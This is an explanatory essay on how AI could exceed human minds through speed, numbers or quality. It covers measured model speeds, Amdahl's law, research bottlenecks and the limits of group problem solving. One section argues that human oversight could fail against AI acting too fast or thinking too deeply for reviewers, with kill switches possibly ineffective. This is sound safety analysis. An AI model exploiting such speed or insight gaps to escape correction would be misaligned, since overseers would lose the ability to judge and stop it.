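# Speed and quality of thought in AI: why they matter, and why groups of people may not match them

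## Three ways to exceed a human mind: speed, numbers and quality

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains of interest. Breadth is part of the definition. A calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic and a chess program outdoes everyone at chess, but neither can do much else, so neither qualifies. The word usually refers to artificial intelligence, although a person whose mind technology had improved far enough would also count, as AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out. (AISafety.info is a website that publishes introductions to the risks of AI.)

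In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A system could exceed people by thinking faster, by combining a great many minds, or by thinking better. The difference matters in practice wherever people have to supervise AI systems, because a supervisor who is too slow has a different problem from one who cannot follow the reasoning.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, illustrates the three ways with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The notes tentatively suggest, though, that combining minds is mostly a way to get faster or better thinking, and hardly a separate kind of improvement.

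### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but several powers of ten faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original did. Running at 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

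The physical world would seem nearly frozen to such a mind. Bostrom imagines it watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours, though at 10,000 times human speed a half-second fall would seem to last about an hour and twenty minutes. Distance would also matter more. Light travels roughly a million times faster than a jet plane, so to a mind with a millionfold speed advantage, a signal's trip around the globe would seem about as long as the flight does to a person today. Bostrom expects that very fast minds with a lot to discuss would end up on computers in the same building.

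His second form, collective superintelligence, is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any thinking system that exists today, across many very general fields. Firms, universities and countries already have some of this advantage of numbers, and an organisation can increase it by adding members, finding better ones or arranging their work better. Bostrom sets the threshold for superintelligence very high, and a 50 percent rise in world population would come nowhere near it. He defines it relative to the present, and allows that humanity today might seem close to superintelligent by the standards of the Pleistocene, when the population was at most a thousandth of its current size. Collective superintelligence doesn't imply wisdom, since a superbly coordinated society could invent almost anything and still neglect a precaution that would have saved it.

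Bostrom describes MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population, to show what enough people might do. If a scientist of the calibre of Newton or Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. A larger population contains more extremes, so MegaEarth has more rare minds as well as more workers for every job, whereas a crowd of average people would provide only the extra workers.

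Output may not grow with headcount. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued, from his own unpublished count, that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about the same factor. He blamed the way science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, though one of them conceded that the known facts fit either explanation.

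Quality superintelligence, the third form, is a system at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom admits that this idea is murky, because nobody has met a mind above the human range, so he explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Some large animals, such as elephants and whales, probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours. Ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and people have trained chimpanzees and dolphins intensively. None of these animals has complex language or much capacity for abstract reasoning, so raw power and organisation can't fully explain the human lead. Bostrom attributes much of it to particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would exceed human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence exceeds that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

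He also supports the idea with evidence from narrow deficits. People with congenital amusia cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, yet most of them are normal in other respects. Musical ability therefore seems to need specific circuitry in addition to general intelligence. If so, there may be other talents that no human has the circuitry for, and nobody notices that they are missing because everybody lacks them.

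For practical purposes, a quality advantage is the ability to solve problems that ordinary human minds do not solve, even with more people or more time. That last condition separates quality from speed and numbers. If a thousand people, or one person with a thousand years, would solve a problem anyway, a faster or larger system only saves time and labour.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by their direct reach, meaning what each can do right away, and their indirect reach, meaning what each could eventually do by building something better.

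In his view, all three forms of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. A fast enough mind could spend its extra time designing a smarter one, and a smart enough mind could design faster hardware or organise millions of copies of itself. Present-day humanity also has this reach if it can eventually build any form of superintelligence, though it would take far longer.

The three forms differ in direct reach, but Bostrom doubts that they can be strictly ranked, because so much depends on how fast, numerous or clever a given system is. Other things being equal, speed suits long chains of steps that must be done in order. Numbers suit work that can be divided into separate pieces, or that needs many skills and points of view. Quality would be the most capable form "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are in practice beyond the direct reach of the other two.

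Bostrom can describe those problems only in general terms. They would have many interlocking parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check separately, and they might require new concepts too deep or complicated for humans to discover or use. His possible examples are some kinds of art, strategy and scientific breakthrough. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote alone. Nobody has tested this, so the example is only suggestive.

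The claim that some problems are beyond any number of ordinary people is about what those people can solve directly. Bostrom makes an explicit exception for a group that first raises its own intelligence. The claim still holds if ordinary people build a machine that then solves the problem.

### Latency, throughput and the shape of a task

"Fast" has two easily confused meanings. It can refer to latency, the time one piece of work takes from start to finish, or to throughput, the amount of work completed in a given period. Robert Miles, who makes explanatory videos about AI safety, illustrates the difference by comparing two ways to send a large file, over a dial-up internet connection or on a disk in the post.

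A channel can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. A dial-up line carries about 56,000 bits a second, and the first of them arrives almost immediately. A one-terabyte disk that spends two days in the post delivers nothing until it arrives, then eight trillion bits at once. Averaged over the two days, its throughput is about 46 million bits a second, some 800 times that of the telephone line, which would need four and a half years to send the same data. But the disk is useless for sending a one-line message that someone needs within the minute.

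Extra workers raise throughput, but whether they also finish a particular job sooner depends on the job. A parallel task is one that people can divide into parts and do at the same time, such as adding up a thousand numbers. Even a task this easy to divide has some steps that must be done in order, because people can't combine their totals until they have them. One person needs 999 additions. Ten people with a hundred numbers each do 99 additions at the same time, and then one of them does nine more to combine the totals, so the job takes as long as 108 additions. A hundred people with ten numbers each would also take as long as 108 additions, nine to add their own numbers and 99 to combine the totals, unless they divided up the combining too.

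In a serial task, each step needs the result of the one before. In a simulation of a process lasting a thousand seconds, for example, work on second 100 can't begin until second 99 is finished, so an extra worker has nothing to do. Most real work falls between this extreme and tasks that can be fully divided among workers.

A speed advantage helps everywhere along that range because it shortens each step. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. The paper infers that a comparably fast single mind could do anything a group can do, at least as well. It considers variety as an exception, since a group brings different knowledge and approaches to a problem, although one fast mind might also try different approaches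 in turn.

### The corporation as a test case

People who find the worry about superintelligence overblown sometimes reply that large companies are already superintelligent and that the world gets along tolerably well with them. The comparison is a good test of the three forms because large companies have the advantage of numbers.

Groups of people can do an enormous amount of work. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* starts with simple examples. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any single member of its staff. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds the example of passenger aircraft. The best one Boeing can design is surely far better than the best any one Boeing engineer could design alone.

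Adding people does not make a company react faster. "Speed does not parallelize", as Arbital puts it, and a company facing something new must wait for its people to think and then talk to one another. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee may step in at once, as fast as any individual would. The organisation's cleverness lies in having put that employee there with suitable instructions, which may have taken months or years to work out. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of what keeps companies controllable, since even governments can sometimes move quickly enough to deal with them.

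On this view, a company also cannot think much better than its best members. Arbital gives the example of a firm the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, before computers had mastered it. The firm could find its strongest player and let that person play, but it would probably not play much better than that person, and it would lose to the world champion. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Miles reaches a similar conclusion from a simple model in which a group picks the best of its members' ideas.

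AISafety.info summarizes all this in a short article on whether corporations are superintelligent, which concludes that they are, but only in a limited sense. Companies can design a whole smartphone, down to the last component, or serve coffee in thousands of shops at the same time, but they will never write an operating system in one minute, however many people they hire. On quality, the article argues that if ten thousand average physicists had worked together to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, before anyone else had done so, they would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded, because he "was thinking on a qualitatively higher level". The article offers this as an illustration and gives no evidence for it, either from how Einstein reached the theory or from research on groups.

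One reader of the AISafety.info article objected that these limits may hold for people who merely work side by side, but that a sufficiently clever organisation of human-level minds might in effect emulate a greater mind, and so gain depth or even speed. Bostrom allows for the gain in depth, since he thinks a collective whose members became integrated enough could turn into a single mind with a quality advantage. The gain in speed is harder to defend, because no way of organising people makes any one of them take a step faster.

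An AI system could have more than one of the three advantages. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes powerful AI that could run as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world and other software might slow it down. A company with a million employees can't work at anything near that speed.

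### The argument about oversight

AISafety.info ends its article by warning that AI systems might one day think exceptional thoughts, at high speed and in great numbers, and so present challenges that corporations never have. Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI system does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Applied to oversight, the worry becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion.

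1. AI systems may come to think much faster than people.
2. Some insights lie beyond the direct reach of any number of ordinary people.
3. AI systems may reach or pass the level of thinking that such insights require.
4. Ordinary people carry out oversight, in groups and at human speed.
5. Therefore oversight of such systems fails, unless something closes the gap.

The fourth premise reflects how writers on the subject usually understand human oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes it as supervision by at least one natural person, who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. But according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer also needs usable evidence, time to assess it and some means of changing the outcome. Without these, approval becomes largely a formality.

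The premises threaten different items on that list. Speed takes away the time overseers need. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes how hard it is to oversee AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when they act at superhuman speed and scale and interact with one another. It warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on them. The second and third premises affect the evidence. Even with a full record of what a system did and as much time as they want, a group of overseers may be unable to tell whether its reasoning was sound.

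The argument therefore has two independent branches. A system could act too fast for its overseers to keep up without being cleverer than they are, or could out-think them without being faster. The "something" in the conclusion might be automatic checks, limits on what a system may do without further permission, help from other AI systems, or a way for people to verify answers they could never have found.

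## How fast AI systems think, and what extra speed can buy

That argument's first premise is that AI systems may come to think much faster than people. Many writers support it by comparing the parts of computers and brains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom expects digital minds to have components ten million times faster than neurons, and signals about two million times faster than the brain's. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while transistors, the switches in a computer chip, can switch billions of times. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while signals in wires and optical cables travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

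### Component speeds and thinking speeds

How fast a mind thinks also depends on how many steps it must take in a row to complete a thought. If a machine's parts are ten million times faster than neurons but it needs ten million times as many steps, it thinks at human speed.

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suppose that a digital mind needs 1,000 transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike. A transistor that switches a billion times a second could then do the work of a million spikes per second, compared with about a hundred per second for a fast neuron, so the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a person. They offer this as an illustration of what physics permits, not as a prediction, though they would be surprised if the true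 number of operations were much above 1,000.

Today's language models work differently from a simulated brain, and their chains of steps are much longer. A language model writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on an internet forum, estimates how long one token takes on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but fetching a number from even the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The model mainly multiplies large tables of numbers, and a multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large model might have 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. That makes 200 multiplications and 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

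In twenty milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks 20 million times, while a neuron firing a hundred times a second would fire twice. The long chain of operations therefore uses up most of the speed advantage of the chip's faster components.

The post's author concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people. The brain's raw computing power, commonly estimated at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would be enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. A commenter objected that speed should be judged by how fast a system solves actual problems. The author then accepted that models write perhaps twenty times as fast as people, but pointed out that computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times as fast. The advantage varies so much between these tasks that no single figure can express how much faster machines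 think.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on AI chips, thought that purpose-built hardware could run a model a million times faster than a brain. The hardware would have a separate circuit for every connection in the model and need about 310,000 times as much silicon. The post's author doubted this, because signals take time to cross such a large machine and each layer still can't start until the one before it finishes. Even the engineer expected little demand for it, since slower systems that share hardware earn more money. The component ratios give at most a rough idea of how much improvement physics allows.

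### Why models write one token at a time

A language model generates each token by running a calculation over all the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. It can't generate the 501st token before it has the 500th, so writing is serial. Reading a prompt is easier to speed up, because all the words are there from the start and the model can process them together.

Memory speed is another limit. To produce each token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory. These are the billions of numbers that encode what the model learned in training. Suppose a model has 31 billion parameters of one byte each, and the chip can read three trillion bytes a second. Reading them all takes about ten milliseconds, which limits a single stream of text to about 100 tokens a second, however fast the chip does the arithmetic. Engineers can split the model across several chips, but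 then the chips need time to exchange results.

Engineers can raise the limit in several ways. Some specialised chips keep the parameters in very fast memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Another method, speculative decoding, uses a small, fast model to predict the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. This saves time because the large model can check several tokens in parallel but has to write them one at a time.

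### Measured speeds in late 2026

Most of the leading AI models wrote about 50 to 140 tokens a second in autumn 2026, according to the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, from August 2026, announced a service that runs its model GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. The fastest model on the leaderboard, Celeris-1, writes 1,581 tokens a second, though Artificial Analysis lists no score for its ability. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports a median of 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small model, on its Groq 3 LPX hardware.

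For comparison, *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives 120 words a minute for an advanced typist and 160 for a narrator whom listeners can follow comfortably. American students in a survey of 12,000 read 300 words a minute on average, according to *Does the mean adequately represent reading performance?* The table converts all these figures to the same units.

| | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of narration speed |
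|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 2.7 | 120 | 0.75 |
| Narrator | 3.6 | 160 | 1 |
| Average reader | 6.7 | 300 | 1.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 67 | 3,000 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 94 | 4,200 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 34,000 | 210 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 71,000 | 440 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 154,000 | 960 |

The same model can run much faster on different hardware. Gemma 4 31B writes 35 to 61 tokens a second on the ordinary services that Artificial Analysis tracks, so the special hardware makes it roughly 55 to 100 times faster.

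Zheng and Meister estimate the speed of human thought and behaviour in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so a typist who produces ten letters a second works at about ten bits a second. People may think faster than they can speak or type, so tasks with less movement are also relevant, and they give similar results. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studies the cube for about 5.5 seconds to learn which of roughly 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements it is in, which works out to about 12 bits a second. They conclude that human thought and behaviour generally run at about ten bits a second.

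*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that other researchers contest the figure of ten bits a second. Zheng and Meister's own table contains higher values, such as 39 bits a second for speech in 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. At one bit per letter, a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 375 bits a second, which is about 37 times the ten-bit figure but only about nine times the rates for speech and reading. The comparison is crude because nobody knows how much human thought one token of a model's reasoning corresponds to.

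A model that writes quickly may still take a long time to answer, because most leading models reason at length first. Claude Opus 5.5 takes about 17 seconds to complete a short answer at its lowest effort setting and ten and a half minutes at its highest, and its score on Artificial Analysis' index of ability rises from 35 to 59. At the second-highest setting it scores 57 and finishes in two and a half minutes, so the last two points take about eight more minutes. At 94 tokens a second, a model can write about 40,000 words in ten minutes, which a narrator would need more than four hours to read aloud.

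For whole tasks, the advantage over people seems to be smaller than the table suggests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than skilled people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly software problems with clear criteria for success. Agents are faster partly because they often write a program correctly in one go and have less to look up. METR gives no exact ratio because agents' times vary so much with the service and the set-up. It also thinks its human times are probably too long, since the people it hired knew less about each task than people who do such work every day.

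METR's better-known measure, the "time horizon", is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. It is easily mistaken for the time the agent spends working. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that by 2026 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. But METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so there is little systematic evidence on how fast agents do work that would take a person several days.

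### One fast copy or many copies

The limit of 50 or 100 tokens a second applies to one stream of text. A chip can work on many streams at once, because it can use each parameter it fetches from memory for all of them. Serving more streams at once raises a provider's total output but tends to slow each one down, so a customer who wants a single fast copy has to pay more. In February 2026, the programmer Simon Willison recorded prices for Anthropic's fast mode that were six times the ordinary ones.

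Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. One copy of a model writing 100 tokens a second without a break produces 8.6 million a day, so it would take more than a million copies to produce that many.

Chan and colleagues convert tokens into human labour using a benchmark of AI research tasks, in which models wrote about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours. If that corresponds to one researcher's working day, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers. They say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes future systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

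None of this makes any single piece of work finish sooner. At 100 tokens a second, one copy needs 83 minutes to write 500,000 tokens, about a sixth of an eight-hour day, plus whatever time its programs take to run. That fits METR's "several times faster". Twenty million researchers' worth of output comes from running many copies, each with a speed advantage closer to six. At 750 tokens a second, the same writing would take 11 minutes.

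### How much thought fits in a day

A mind that runs *k* times as fast as a person's does *k* days of thinking in each calendar day. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, describes AI researchers that think at 50 times human speed in September 2027. At that speed, a day holds 50 days of thought, or about seven weeks. At Bostrom's figure of 10,000 times human speed, it holds about 27 years. During a person's one-hour meeting, the first mind would have about two days of thought and the second almost 14 months.

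Software also works through the night. In 24 hours, a system running at 50 times human speed would do 1,200 hours of thinking, or thirty 40-hour working weeks. Even one running at human speed would do more than four working weeks of thinking in a calendar week.

Amodei predicted that powerful AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, which means it could do between ten days and a little over three months of human thinking in a day. In 2026, ordinary services already write at speeds in the lower part of that range, and fast services write at speeds above it. Most agents probably still complete whole tasks at speeds below it.

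Extra thinking time helps only a mind that can use it. The writer Vernor Vinge made this point with the example of a speeded-up dog. For a mind that can search through possibilities, extra time sometimes makes up for a lack of skill. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue played chess about as well as Garry Kasparov, the world champion. According to a forum post, chess programs on ordinary computers could also match the best players, but only with far more thinking time than the humans had. Faster computers would have let those programs play better under tournament time limits.

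### Amdahl's law

Few projects consist entirely of thinking, so thinking a thousand times faster rarely gets them done a thousand times sooner. Suppose a project takes one year, and *f* is the share of that year that people spend thinking. The rest, 1 − *f*, goes on everything else, such as waiting for results or for deliveries. If the thinking becomes *k* times faster, it takes *f*/*k* of a year, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project now takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*k* years. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speedup:

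speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in the 1960s about the gains from adding processors to a computer. Even if thought took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of time that is thinking | Thought 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
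| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

When thinking takes up 90 percent of the time on a task, going from 100 to 1,000 times human thinking speed hardly helps, because almost all the remaining time is spent on other things. Raising the share of thinking from 90 to 99 percent helps much more. The first step in estimating what a very fast AI system could do in a field is therefore to find out how much of the work is thinking.

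In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) estimates how much AI could speed up several fields. Duraisamy, a turbulence researcher, lists five things that limit science: deep insight, routine labour, experiments and data, equipment and money, and verification and regulatory approval. AI mostly speeds up the first two. In pure mathematics he puts their share at perhaps 90 percent, so perfect AI could make the field ten times faster. In commercial aviation he puts it at about 30 percent, because companies must build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and replace fleets. Perfect AI would therefore speed up aviation by a factor of only about 1.4. These percentages are his guesses, and he accepts that they might change once AI passes some threshold.

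*AI 2027* describes a similar effect. At one point in the scenario, a company runs 200,000 copies of an AI programmer, each at 30 times human speed, but its research goes only four times as fast as before because it lacks the computing power for more experiments. If only the speed of each copy mattered, Amdahl's law would give this fourfold speedup when thinking made up about 78 percent of the work.

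### Do experiments set the pace?

People who doubt that fast AI would transform science quickly usually argue that physical work would slow it down. Duraisamy says an AI system might design a promising drug in hours, but making the drug and testing it on animals and people would still take years. Amodei expects a great deal from AI, but accepts much of this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He therefore thinks a project such as curing cancer may have a minimum duration, however intelligent the AI is.

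Adding workers doesn't remove the problem. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they need several rounds of finding an improvement, installing it and testing it. AI research faces the same limit. Extra computers let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten those. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow AI research.

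One of three main replies is that a fast thinker could manage with fewer experiments. Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work stays the same, but at 50 times human speed, a thinker would have the equivalent of almost a year to plan the next experiment while a week-long one runs. Suppose thinking takes up 90 percent of a project's time and becomes 1,000 times faster. If better planning also cuts the time for everything else to a fifth, the project's overall speedup rises from about 10 times to about 48 times.

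Amodei gives some evidence that biology is often short of ideas. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that a small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks that if there were many more talented researchers, they could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His argument is about talent and numbers as much as speed, and it doesn't apply to every field. He says that particle physicists already have plenty of theories but lack the data to choose between them.

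The second reply is that simulation can replace some physical tests. Trammell's engineers could test many improvements at once if they had an accurate enough simulator of their factory. But someone has to collect the measurements that make a simulator accurate. Duraisamy points out that AI weather forecasting depends on more than fifty years of work on simulations and sensor data. He guesses that the data behind AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took 100,000 years of doctoral students' work. A fast system can use such data almost immediately, but in a field where nobody has collected them, it would have to wait.

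Forecasts depend heavily on how far thought can replace experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones makes AI's effect on a field's speed depend on the strength of the bottlenecks, as well as on the two quantities in Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law is the extreme case in which thought can't replace anything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse use a formula that allows some substitution. They multiply cognitive labour to the power 0.7 by physical inputs to the power 0.3, because wages make up about 70 percent of research spending in the United States. With a thousand times as much cognitive labour and the same physical inputs, this formula gives 126 times as much research effort, before allowing for diminishing returns. If thinking takes 70 percent of the time and becomes a thousand times faster,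 Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 3.3. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since the first uses shares of cost and the second uses shares of time, but most of the difference comes from the assumption about substitution.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well more thinking can substitute for computing power in AI research. In their main model, researchers can easily make up for having less computing power by thinking more. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading systems, they can hardly do so. The data were too limited to settle which model is right. Much depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work on a large scale, and Chan and colleagues think researchers might get better at this.

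The third reply is that some fields need few or no physical experiments. Mathematics is the clearest case, and much of software comes close. AI research is in between, since its experiments run on computers but can be long and expensive. OpenAI says its researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning, but with its fast service they are beginning to fit several rounds into a working day. This claim comes from a product announcement without measurements, but it suggests that waiting for the model was part of the delay.

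Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate, using estimates from past data, that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. They also accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Amodei similarly expects the outside world to hold AI back heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of the obstacles later.

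Bottlenecks can also slow a remedy more than the danger it is meant to counter. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads without help, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, although slow decisions within organisations might still delay the defenders.

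## What groups of ordinary people can and cannot do together

The second premise of the argument about oversight is that there are some insights that ordinary people cannot reach directly, no matter how many of them work together. Adding people helps with a lot of mental work, so whether the premise is true depends on how a group combines its members' separate efforts into one result.

A group can achieve more than one person in at least five ways, all of which appear in AI Impacts' list of mechanisms. People can add up their work, as the staff of an accounting firm do when they prepare more tax returns than one accountant could. They can also specialise, average their estimates so that individual errors cancel out, notice one another's mistakes, or each suggest an idea and pick the best. The possible gains differ enormously, and some have a limit that adding people can hardly raise.

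### Which mechanism fits which task

The psychologist Steiner argued in *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966) that a group's achievement depends on its task, its members' abilities and motivation, and how they coordinate. He sorted tasks by how members' contributions combine. The table follows the outline of his types in *Task performance*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Oregon.

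| Type of task | How contributions combine | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The group's output is the sum | Tug of war | Better than the best member |
| Compensatory | The group takes an average | Guessing a weight | Better than most members |
| Disjunctive | The group adopts one member's answer | A logic puzzle | As good as the best member, if the group recognises who is right |
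| Conjunctive | Everyone has to succeed | Climbers on one rope | As good as the worst member |
| Discretionary | The group chooses its own method | Judging a competition | Depends on the method |

Adding up members' work suits additive tasks, averaging their answers suits compensatory tasks, and picking the best idea suits disjunctive tasks. Noticing mistakes also helps with disjunctive tasks, because it makes the group more likely to adopt the right answer.

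Specialising works only if people can divide the task. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives moving a piano as an example of a task they can't divide, since everyone has to lift at the same time. Engineers can divide the work of designing a rocket, with one working on the engine while another works on the electronics. Miles points out that such a team can be very good at more things than any single engineer could be, but each part of the rocket is still only as good as the best specialist could make it.

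Even when a task only requires people to add their efforts together, a group usually produces less than the sum of what its members could do alone. The French engineer Max Ringelmann had men pull on a rope alone and in groups. In groups of eight, they pulled with only 49 percent of their average individual strength, so eight men pulled about as hard as four would have at full strength. Ingham and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, could trace this famous figure only to a short summary from 1927. Steiner's theory attributes the gap between what a group could do and what it does to poor coordination and lower effort.

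Averaging people's guesses can work very well. According to the University of Bath, researchers asked visitors to a science museum to guess how many marbles were in a jar, then put the more than 2,000 guesses into random groups. With more than 40 people in a group, the average was better than the best quarter of individual guesses. If people's errors are independent, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so when a typical guess is off by 200 marbles, the average of 100 guesses is typically off by about 20. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that everybody shares, and it can't combine answers such as proofs, which have no average.

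For questions with a few possible answers, a group can vote instead. Adding voters helps when most are likely to be right and hurts when most are likely to be wrong. Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018) quotes a paper by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, who argue that smaller crowds therefore do better on a realistic mix of easy and surprisingly difficult questions.

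For example, suppose each voter has a 90 percent chance of being right on nine questions out of ten, but only a 40 percent chance on the tenth. A single voter gets 85 percent right on average. If they vote independently, a committee of 11 gets about 92 percent right, but an assembly of 101 gets only about 90 percent. The committee already gets nearly all the easy questions right, and the assembly almost always gets the hard one wrong.

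### The chance that somebody finds the answer

Many intellectual problems are disjunctive, meaning that a group solves them if any one member does. In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw compared 21 students working alone with five groups of four on three classic puzzles. In the first, three jealous husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a small boat. The second is a similar crossing with missionaries and cannibals. The third is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one.

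Overall, the groups solved 53 percent of the puzzles they tried, and the individuals solved 8 percent. Shaw attributed the difference to group members rejecting one another's wrong suggestions. But a group of four would have had an advantage even if its members had never spoken, because it had four chances of including someone who could solve the puzzle.

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, worked out how large that advantage is. If one person solves a problem with probability *p*, that person fails with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* members of a group fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, provided their chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

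group's chance = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The formula also assumes that the rest of the group accepts a correct answer as soon as one member has it. The last column shows the figures it gives when applied to Shaw's results.

| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Formula's prediction for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous husbands | 3 of 21 (14%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
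| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 (10%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

On two of the puzzles, the prediction is close enough that chance could explain the difference. The formula fails on the missionaries puzzle, but 21 students are too few to estimate a small probability reliably. If one student in ten could solve that puzzle, all 21 would still fail about one time in nine, and the formula would predict success for 34 percent of the groups. The evidence for the groups is even weaker. Two of the five groups solved all the puzzles and two solved none, so a few able students might account for most of the result.

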